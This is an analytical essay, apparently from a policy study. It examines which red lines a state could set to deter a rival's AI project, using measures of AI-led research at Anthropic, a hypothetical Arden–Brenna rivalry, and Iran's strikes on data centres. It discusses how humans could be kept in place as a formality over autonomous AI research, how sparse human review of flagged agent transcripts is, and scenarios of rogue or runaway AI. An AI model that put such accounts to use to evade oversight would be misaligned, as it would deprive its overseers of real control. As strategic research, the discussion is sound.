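In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. It did not reach full autonomy in any area measured.

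A red line at full autonomy would have shown no change over those six months. Anthropic would have crossed a line set at AI leading a quarter of all work, but that line would have the flaw Altman and Miller call arbitrariness, because nothing special happens between 24 and 26 percent.

The index is also a weak basis for threatening an attack. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

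A jump in the share of work that Claude leads also does not mean that progress has sped up by nearly as much. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report that Anthropic issued with the model that same month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times.

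The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

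| Measure of automation at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|
| Work that Claude does with no human involved | None |
| Work that Claude leads under supervision | 26% |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% |
| Speed of capability gains, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity, compared with having no AI | About 12 times |

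METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and because one person's extra output does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. But a foreign intelligence agency that obtained only those polls might be badly frightened, while another that learned only that nothing at the same company was fully autonomous in those same few months might relax.

The figures also suggest that a rival could become dangerous without recursive self-improvement. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Progress at nearly double speed, with people still directing the work, supports METR's concern. A laboratory that kept up this pace for several years while its rivals did not could open a large lead without crossing a red line set at full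 autonomy.

Even reviewers with privileged access can be unsure whether a company has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that by the autumn Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Amos Yadlin and Netanyahu had a similar disagreement about Iran's uranium, even though uranium can be measured in kilograms.

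### What an outsider could see of a recursion

Foreign governments can learn little from public information about how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot reveal this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Some of the acceleration METR measured came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

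Even the METR report gives outsiders less than its conclusions suggest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason would be even stronger if the reader were a rival state, because a developer that wanted to prove it was below the line would have to show how its research works, which would help the rival catch up.

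Spies might do better, since Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or iPhones would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Anthropic drew its index partly from Slack, so a spy with the same messages could in principle compile a similar one, but interpreting it would be harder. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A foreign agency would probably be no more certain, though it might be more inclined to assume the worst.

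Satellites and electricity meters would not show whether a recursion was under way. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times the 10,000 copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, although each imagined copy is far more capable. Today's work differs from a recursion in that people set the goals and approve the results, and a data centre uses the same power whether or not they do.

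A developer could also keep people in place for show. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officers who supervise military AI may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Researchers could do the same, and a company that knew a rival would attack a "fully autonomous" project would have reason to keep a few people approving the AI's actions. Even a developer with honest intentions may leave little of the review to people. According to Anthropic's published figures, automated monitors check every action its agents take and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 high-priority cases go to people. To make the line precise, a government would have to say how much human judgment is enough, and it would then need a way to check whether reviewers were exercising that judgment.

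Recursion is still useful as a trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without humans would be an obvious reason for alarm, and a warning against it does very little harm to ordinary AI businesses. But a government relying only on that line would probably learn late that a rival had crossed it, and could spend the years before that watching the rival approach with no agreed point at which to object.

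### Training compute

Unlike recursion, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) can be given an exact limit. Governments have already used such limits for less drastic purposes. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a 2025 California law uses the same number to decide which developers it covers. Developers plan their training runs in advance and know precisely how much compute they use.

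Compute is also a good guide to ability at any one time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. But a fixed compute limit becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a given capability needs one third of the compute after one year and one ninth after two. Suppose a state draws its line at 10²⁶ operations because it fears what a model trained with that much compute can do. Two years later, its rival can build an equally able model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit.

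In the best-known estimate, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is close to a threefold reduction each year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to fourteen months. Over two years, an eight-month halving time would cut the compute a rival needs to one eighth. A fourteen-month halving time would cut it to almost a third, and a five-month one to one twenty-eighth, so even the size of the correction for this progress is uncertain.

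That estimate covers progress only up to 2023. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which implies the company has found other ways to improve its models more quickly. If competitors are doing the same, a fixed limit now goes out of date faster than the older figures suggest.

The state could lower the limit each year, in this example to a third of its previous level. But the rival would have to accept a stricter demand every year, and the limit would gradually reach smaller companies and then universities. The limit would also miss improvements made after the main training run. MIRI notes that further training, and software that lets a model use tools and work through long sequences of steps, can greatly increase what a finished model can do. A recursion also consists largely of running models that are already trained.

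A limit on training computation is also hard to monitor. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 40 percent of its rated speed and reaches 10²⁶ operations in roughly a month. Satellite images can reveal a building that holds that many chips, but not whether the chips are training one large model, training several small ones or answering customers' questions. A developer could also divide the work among several sites. The rival would know exactly when it crossed the line, but the threatening state might not find out until the training run was over.

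### A cyber or biological skill

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to watch for three capabilities instead of waiting for "AGI": fully autonomous AI research, highly sophisticated cyberattack, and expert-level virology. Naming a capability helps because it identifies a harm people can picture. A state could tell its rival that it will not tolerate AI able to disable a national power grid, and the rival would understand the concern.

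It would be much less clear when a model had reached "expert-level virology". By early 2025, according to the same paper, some leading systems without safeguards were already outperforming experts on numerous virology benchmarks. On one reading, then, developers had crossed the line before anyone considered threatening them over it. On a stricter reading, the AI must be able to guide a novice all the way to a working weapon, and a benchmark score does not establish that. An agreed test would help, but a government that published its test would also show developers how to stay just below the passing mark.

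Developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a red line. MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Training a model to write better programs is likely to make it better at attacking them too, so a company trying to build a coding assistant could produce a cyberweapon. As the invented example in the argument for ambiguity showed, a rival with poor control over its position reacts to a clear line much as it would to a hidden one.

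Sabotage also comes too late when the red line is a skill, because tests reveal the skill only after the model exists. By then, the developer can copy the model's files to another site, so bombing the original data centre would slow work on the next model but not remove the current one. Governments also want offensive cyber skills for their own forces, and a state that has them will struggle to justify attacking another for getting them.

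Virology is also a poor fit for a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues treat engineered disease mainly as something terrorists might spread, and they propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Rival governments share that interest, so an agreement on safeguards suits the problem better than a threat to wreck a laboratory.

### Hardened sites and national projects

A line against burying or fortifying data centres protects the ability to enforce every other line. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Burying a large data centre is slow and hard to disguise, so this line is likely to give the state making the threat at least as much time to respond as any other candidate.

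A red line against burying data centres has a weakness, which is that a rival can become dangerous without crossing it. A company could use AI to build successively better AI in an ordinary building. Delaney also mentions that training could be spread across many sites, which would make a project harder to destroy without any digging. Software also provides much of a data centre's protection. Every company patches its systems against criminals, and no foreign government can sensibly call that a hostile act, although enough patching would shut out that government's saboteurs.

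Hiding a data centre is a worse trigger for a red line than hardening one, because a threat against a hidden site deters a government only if it expects the site to be found. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily, because the buildings are big and need a lot of power. That may hold for the largest, but foreign agencies took more than two years to notice an Iranian enrichment plant under a mountain.

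A national project to build superintelligence would be easier to detect. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a project as a compound in the American desert housing top researchers, and they expect satellites to spot it easily. New laws, large budgets and the sudden disappearance of well-known scientists from public life would also be evidence.

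A red line against seeking a monopoly depends on a government's motive. A government building an enormous data centre for its hospitals and army could sincerely deny wanting dominance without convincing a rival that sincerely believed otherwise. Lebovic criticised the search for tangible red lines for Iran because it neglected intentions. A line against seeking a monopoly has the opposite flaw, because it specifies nothing that can be counted.

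Superintelligence could also come from companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If a trigger names only state projects, a government can avoid it by leaving the work to companies and taking control near the end. If the trigger also covers companies, the most advanced ones may already have met it, since some of them say they aim to build superintelligence.

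### Concentrations of advanced chips

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the physical inputs, either the factories that make advanced chips or the gathering of those chips into large data centres. With present methods, training a leading model requires a great many of these chips. Both sides could count them and would be counting the same thing. The deterring state would also have longer to act, because the chips have to arrive before training can start.

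The drawback is that much harmless work would also cross the line. In a draft treaty of November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed international monitoring for any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, which then cost about half a million dollars in total. Many universities and ordinary businesses own more than that. At the speed assumed above, sixteen chips would need almost 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. MIRI set the figure this low partly because of the same efficiency gains that erode a limit on compute. Its draft asks for monitoring, not air strikes, and the same threshold would be absurdly low as a trigger for attack.

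A red line set at a much higher number of chips would spare the universities, but the leading American companies already have data centres with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It is too late to deter them from building such centres. Demanding that they dismantle the centres would be compellence, aimed at some of the richest companies in the world.

A red line at the chip factories would also tie a dispute over AI to Taiwan, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the West's sole source of high-end AI chips. A Chinese threat against those factories would be a threat against Taiwan, which the United States tries to deter. Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, so this line would be a very poor choice for a state that wanted to keep the two disputes separate.

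### Early lines and late lines

Moving a line earlier generally makes a crossing easier to see and leaves more time to respond, but it also catches more harmless work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 sites worldwide exceed an early limit on chips, and five of them will run dangerous projects. A state that watches the limit will find all five, along with 495 harmless sites. If it waits for signs of a recursion instead, it may find six suspicious projects, two of them dangerous. It would then threaten far fewer innocent people but miss three dangerous projects.

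Threats are also more credible when they concern more harmful developments. A rival will easily believe that a frightened government would attack an AI system that was designing its own successors unsupervised, but will find it hard to believe that the same government would start a war over a warehouse of chips that might have a harmless use, such as recommending films. A state therefore has the least reason to attack over the red lines it can monitor best, and it is least likely to notice in time the developments that would most plausibly drive it to attack.

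Nuclear programs posed the same choice, but it was easier because enrichment to weapons grade has few civilian uses. A state could forbid it and still allow most peaceful nuclear work. AI development has no comparable stage that outsiders can recognise. The skills that would make a model a good AI researcher are largely the ones that make it a good programmer, and companies sell those to any paying customer.

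A government could partly solve this problem by requiring several signs together. It might threaten sabotage only against a site that holds more than a stated number of chips, lies underground or behind military security, and serves no outside customers. That definition would exclude most commercial data centres, and a satellite could check some of it. But a combined trigger is easier to evade than any one of its parts, because a rival has to avoid only one of them. For example, the rival could sell a little computing time from an otherwise secret site, and the threatening state would have to decide whether a few customers made the site harmless.

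## Declaring or staying vague in an AI rivalry

Every candidate trigger has a serious flaw, so a worried government would have to decide whether a flawed red line is better than none. A hypothetical case, played out once with a declared line and once without, shows how the choice might affect the outcome.

Arden and Brenna are rival countries with nuclear weapons and leading AI companies. In January Brenna begins gathering 400,000 advanced chips at two sites, and AI systems lead about a third of the research at its main laboratory. On present trends they will lead two thirds of it by July and nearly all by December, and the laboratory could run without human researchers by the following spring. Arden has informants at the laboratory but usually learns about changes there three months late. It also has secret access to the software that controls the cooling at one site.

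### Arden announces a line

In January, Arden's president says publicly that her country will not allow fully automated AI research and will use all necessary means to stop it. Brenna's leaders conclude that they can safely do anything short of full automation. They buy more chips and automate faster, because Arden has in effect agreed to tolerate any lead they gain without crossing that line.

They also start hiding things. The laboratory keeps two hundred researchers to approve the AI's decisions and moves the records of those decisions off networks that spies might reach. Brenna might do this even if it planned to stop at 95 percent, for fear that Arden would mistake 95 for 100.

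By December only the last step remains, and the announcement now does some good. Brenna's leaders know that this step could bring an attack, so someone in the cabinet has to argue that it is worth the risk. If they expect the automated laboratory to need a year to produce anything decisive, they will probably stop, at least for a while. If they expect it to need two months, they may hurry, since Arden would not find out until the third month. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race to AGI with a similar pattern, in which verification of research slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage.

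Suppose Brenna goes ahead more slowly, and in April Arden's informants report that the two hundred researchers approve everything the AI proposes. The president's advisers disagree about whether this counts as full automation. The president can attack on disputed evidence, announce that Brenna has not crossed the line, or say nothing and let other governments conclude that she was bluffing.

### Arden says nothing

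Now suppose Arden never states a line. Brenna's ministers can tell Arden is anxious, but they disagree about what it would do. One thinks the chips alone already cross Arden's line, and another thinks Arden would never attack a nuclear power. MIRI notes that deep uncertainty could push governments towards caution or towards taking risks to escape a disaster they think is coming. In Brenna, the second minister's view suits everyone who wants the project to continue, so it will probably prevail. If the first minister wins, Brenna may slow down, or it may bury the chips, not knowing that Arden cared more about the automation.

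In July Arden uses its secret access to make the cooling fail. Thousands of chips overheat, Brenna loses six weeks, and its engineers blame a faulty software update. In October Arden repeats the attack, and investigators find malicious code. They suspect Arden but cannot rule out a third country or one of the laboratory's own AI systems. They also do not know the attack's purpose. Arden wanted to slow the automation of research. Brenna's generals fear that Arden was testing a weapon for the first day of a war, and they put their forces on alert.

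Arden's president still has choices that she gave up in the first version. If she learns in November that her advisers exaggerated the danger, she can stop the sabotage without admitting anything. But if the danger grows, she will eventually have to tell Brenna what she wants. By then AI will be doing most of the research, and her warning will be a demand to reverse course, which Brenna will find harder to obey than a warning in January.

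### What a public line teaches a rival to hide

Announcing a line can spoil the evidence the state needs to enforce it. Suppose Arden watches for one sign of full automation, a steep fall in the number of people using the laboratory's internal systems. Before looking, it puts the chance that Brenna has crossed the line at 10 percent. The sign appears in 80 percent of crossings and in 20 percent of cases where Brenna has not crossed, perhaps because of a reorganisation. Once the line is public, Brenna keeps people logged in for show, so the sign appears in only 30 percent of crossings.

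| | Line secret | Line public |
|---|---|---|
| Real crossings that produce the sign | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a crossing if Arden sees the sign | 31% | 14% |
| Chance of a crossing if Arden does not see it | 3% | 9% |

Concealment makes Arden less certain when it sees the sign and less reassured when it does not. Losing that reassurance may be more dangerous, because it could lead a frightened government to attack a laboratory that looks quiet and has done nothing.

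Announcing a line also lets a rival that is keeping to it know what evidence to show. Brenna could let foreign visitors question its researchers about decisions they had overruled. In the second version, it would not know which evidence might calm Arden. Announcing a line therefore does the most harm when the rival can easily fake compliance, as it can with human approval, and the least when it cannot, as with buildings full of chips. MIRI prefers early, physical lines because outsiders can monitor them, which also makes them safer to announce.

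### Enforcing a public threat in secret

A public red line leads people to expect a visible response, but covert sabotage is meant to stay hidden. If Arden announced its line and then secretly wrecked Brenna's cooling, Arden's voters and allies would see that the line had been crossed but not that Arden had responded. Arden could reveal the sabotage, but that would show Brenna which access to close and give it a public grievance. Declaring a line therefore pushes a state to escalate towards attacks that people can see.

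Critics find the threat least believable on those higher rungs. Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues have argued against MAIM that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MIRI has similar doubts about cyberattacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, and a developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

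MIRI's essay also describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly. The essay's writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls the sample limited. If each side lost a quarter of its working time to sabotage, a project due in twelve months would take sixteen, and whichever side was ahead would stay ahead. The four-month delay could be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement, but it would not satisfy the supporters of a president who had promised to stop the project.

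Secret sabotage suits a silent policy better, but the victim may misread it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports on exercises in which participants, acting as the US National Security Council's senior committee, recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. Brenna's investigators would also need to establish responsibility, but for a human attack that could pass for a runaway AI. If they blamed their own system, Brenna might shut it down, which would suit Arden, but if they blamed a third country, Brenna might retaliate against that country.

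A public line removes some of this confusion, since Brenna would at least know what Arden objected to. It also makes Arden the obvious suspect after any fire at the laboratory, even an accidental one. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Once Arden had drawn a public line, such a country could take the less drastic step of sabotaging Brenna and leaving Arden to take the blame.

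Brenna might draw its own red line around its data centres. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. The United States would not specify which companies count, and would respond to the first test of the policy "with decisive force". If Brenna adopted the same policy for its data centres, Arden would cross Brenna's red line by sabotaging them to enforce its own.

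### The declaring state's own companies

Arden would also have to decide whether its own companies may do what it forbids Brenna to do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Anthropic already reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research under supervision. If the United States drew its line at full automation, American companies' own plans would therefore cross it, and these companies might well reach it before their Chinese competitors.

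Arden's government could hold its own companies to the same line. MIRI interprets MAIM as a policy of limiting AI development at home and threatening sabotage to make rivals do the same. Enforcing the limit at home would help persuade Brenna that Arden feared the technology and did not simply want it for itself. It would also show Brenna what "fully automated" meant in practice. But Arden would need a law that its companies would probably resist, and inspectors who could tell a real review from a formality.

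If Arden exempted its own companies, Brenna would have good reason to think Arden wanted a monopoly. The declaration would increase the fear that drives the race, and Brenna could use the same wording against Arden's laboratories.

Staying vague lets a government put off this choice, because it can object to "dangerous" foreign projects without saying what would make a domestic one dangerous. But its rival will still notice what it allows at home. If Arden lets its own companies fully automate research, Brenna may conclude that full automation is acceptable, or that Arden's limit depends on who is doing the research, and either conclusion would defeat the purpose of Arden's threat.

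### How precise the threat has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that precise lines fixed in advance are "not necessarily essential" to deterrence. They want governments to combine such lines with strategic ambiguity and continuing communication to shape a rival's expectations. A loosely worded line would become clearer as the governments talked. If the talks failed, the rival could learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

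The invented case supports the claim about talking more than the claim about sabotage. Brenna learned nothing from Arden's first attack because the engineers took it for a fault. After the second, Brenna knew that somebody was hostile, but not what it should stop doing. A victim usually needs a public or private message to connect sabotage with particular conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good point that a government willing to send such a message can give a useful warning before it has settled every detail of the limit.

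MIRI regards the lack of clear lines that outsiders can monitor as MAIM's main problem. Under its advice, Arden would object in January, when the chips began to arrive. The essay opens with a similar proposal that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Time* in 2023. He called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the ban. Those members would already have accepted the ban themselves, whereas Arden, without an agreement, would be threatening war over datacenters much like its own. An early line would also cover even more of what the declaring state's companies already do.

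Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that either approach could work. As Mazarr recounts their argument, there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack arrived could prevent the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

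Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. If he is right, nobody will be able to tell when to attack, but governments will also have less reason to attack, because no single step will bring a decisive advantage. His argument is weakest if progress looks gradual but then has a sudden effect. Brenna's laboratory might go from 95 to 100 percent automated with no visible change, and within weeks make discoveries that would have taken people years. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who expect a sudden change may act rashly even if they are wrong.

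Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would attempt sabotage anyway, and that MAIM only makes it more orderly. This is a good reply if governments would attempt it, but if most would not, a public doctrine of sabotage would create some of the danger it is meant to manage.

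### Whether governments would attack at all

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, RAND researchers drew up a framework of factors that push states towards preventive attack, applied it to AGI, and worked through three scenarios. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, and found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. These findings rest on reasoning about hypothetical situations, because nobody has yet fought a war over AGI.

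Arden threatens Brenna because it fears what Brenna might do once it pulls ahead. RAND's second finding suggests, however, that the more likely attacker is a Brenna that has already pulled ahead and wants to keep Arden from catching up. In that position, Brenna might believe that its new technology would let it win with few losses. Arden would then need Brenna to promise to leave Arden's laboratories alone, and a threat against automated research would not replace that promise.

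The risk also depends on what leaders believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that countries have an incentive to wage preventive war if they think AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from the RAND study that teaching officials how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but says most readers would immediately reject the option of keeping people uninformed.

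*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss the danger as science fiction, which may lower the risk of preventive war. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and suggests that governments might do so again, especially if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that announced a red line at recursive self-improvement would teach officials in both countries to watch for it and treat it as a reason for war.

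Officials may not agree on what counts as AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another set of RAND exercises about the American response to AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. A government that had never defined its trigger, even in private, could end up having this argument during a crisis.

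In the executive summary of *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises American officials to use a scenario exercise to work out "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The summary does not mention military strikes. According to press coverage, the body of the report includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the measures for officials to consider, along with diplomacy, spying and cyberattacks, and advises them to weigh the risk of a general war.

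Some retellings went further. An AI-generated entry in a public database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as "suggesting military strikes" to keep China from reaching AGI first. The entry appeared within about a week of the report, which had proposed studying the option, not using it. Foreign officials trying to guess an unstated American limit would have to rely partly on accounts like this one.

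Stokes's summary also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worthwhile: having AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and outsiders might be unable to observe AGI's arrival. Mazarr likewise thinks neither government has so far adopted the outlook MAIM expects. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect their country to be at a profound disadvantage soon. He adds that this could change if either side came to expect strategic defeat.

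### Iran's warnings about data centres

Iran has publicly threatened data centres over their part in a war, not over advances in AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March. Georgia Tech says the drone strikes were the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. It adds that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March.

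Iran's target lists appeared after the first strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported that on 11 March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Iranian state, listed dozens of sites as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centres. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards threatened the facilities of eighteen companies. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, they accused these companies of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians.

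Data Centre Magazine's *Reports* notes that Amazon was not on the second list, yet the next reported strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain. Iran also claimed to have hit a Dubai data centre owned by Oracle, which was on the list, but nobody independently verified this.

A company could not have kept itself safe by heeding Iran's warnings, which identified targets more clearly than the conduct that would trigger a strike. The accusation about targeting data implied that companies should stop doing something, but Amazon suffered a strike even though it was not on the list.

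The strikes show that cheap drones can put large data centres out of service for days. They are much weaker evidence that a government would attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country in peacetime, because Iran was already at war and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

### Threats of force and the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that signaling an intention to use force if certain events occur is an unlawful threat when the force itself would be unlawful. Many red lines signal such an intention. Whether Arden may announce an armed response therefore depends on whether it could lawfully carry one out.

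Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think this covers an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a more distant danger. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Automating AI research is not an armed attack, and Arden would struggle to show that one was imminent.

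Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI program "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe a bid for total dominance, which they say a rival could consider an act of war. Sabotage could then be proportionate self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right that attitudes will change, but this is an argument for changing the law. The same argument would also let Brenna attack Arden's laboratories.

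Vague wording makes a threat harder to challenge as unlawful. "Grave consequences" might mean only trade sanctions, and a government that says nothing has made no public threat. But silence does not make sabotage lawful, since destroying equipment in another country may count as a use of force even if nobody admits to it. Arden could avoid some of this legal difficulty by publicly threatening only lawful penalties, such as export controls, for crossing its red line, though these might not stop Brenna.

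A separate body of law governs what a state may hit once fighting has begun. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply it to the Gulf strikes in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Current or planned military use can satisfy this test, but it is not enough that a developer once trained a model there that armed forces later adopted. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

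Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting Iran's enemies. Klonowska and Schmitt object that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. Arden would have a similar problem if Brenna's laboratory did no military work, because Arden fears weapons that the AI might invent later.

If the laboratory also ran military systems, Arden's legal position would be stronger. The United States and Israel regard an entire mixed-use building as a military target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must also consider the harm to the civilian servers inside. A state that wants its threat to be lawful therefore has a reason to write military use into its trigger. Such a trigger would exclude a purely civilian recursion, even though that might be just as likely to end in a loss of control.

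### Preparing for a rival's success

Some of MAIM's critics would rather prepare for a rival's progress than threaten to stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and does not aim to win the AI race or slow it.

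Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and data centres. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it bases stability on readiness to strike first, whereas stability in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

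The two approaches give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them, while Hendrycks and colleagues would keep them exposed and treat hardening as a provocation. If Arden followed Mazarr while Brenna followed MAIM, Brenna might take Arden's new defences as a sign that its own time to attack was running out. A government that chose resilience would need to explain what it was building, and Mazarr admits that the two powers trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

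Under a policy of resilience, Arden's president would not have to decide in April whether two hundred compliant researchers counted as human control. She would still want to know, so she could prepare her country's defences. Those defences might be enough against a modest Brennan lead or weapons that take years to build. But if Brenna's laboratory lost control of its AI, Arden would have promised not to attack the one place where it might still be possible to shut the system down.

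## Forms between a public line and silence

Arden's president had options between announcing a line in January and keeping quiet until it was almost too late. She could have said exactly what would make her act but left her response vague. She could have made a general public statement and written the details into secret rules for her officials. She could also have given Brenna's leaders a precise private warning, or let them infer her limit from what she tolerated and what she punished.

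| Form | What Arden might say or do | Who can check the message | Who pays if Arden backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger, unspecified response | "We will not accept large chip sites underground, and will respond as we see fit" | Anyone can check the trigger, nobody the response | The president, if she does nothing at all |
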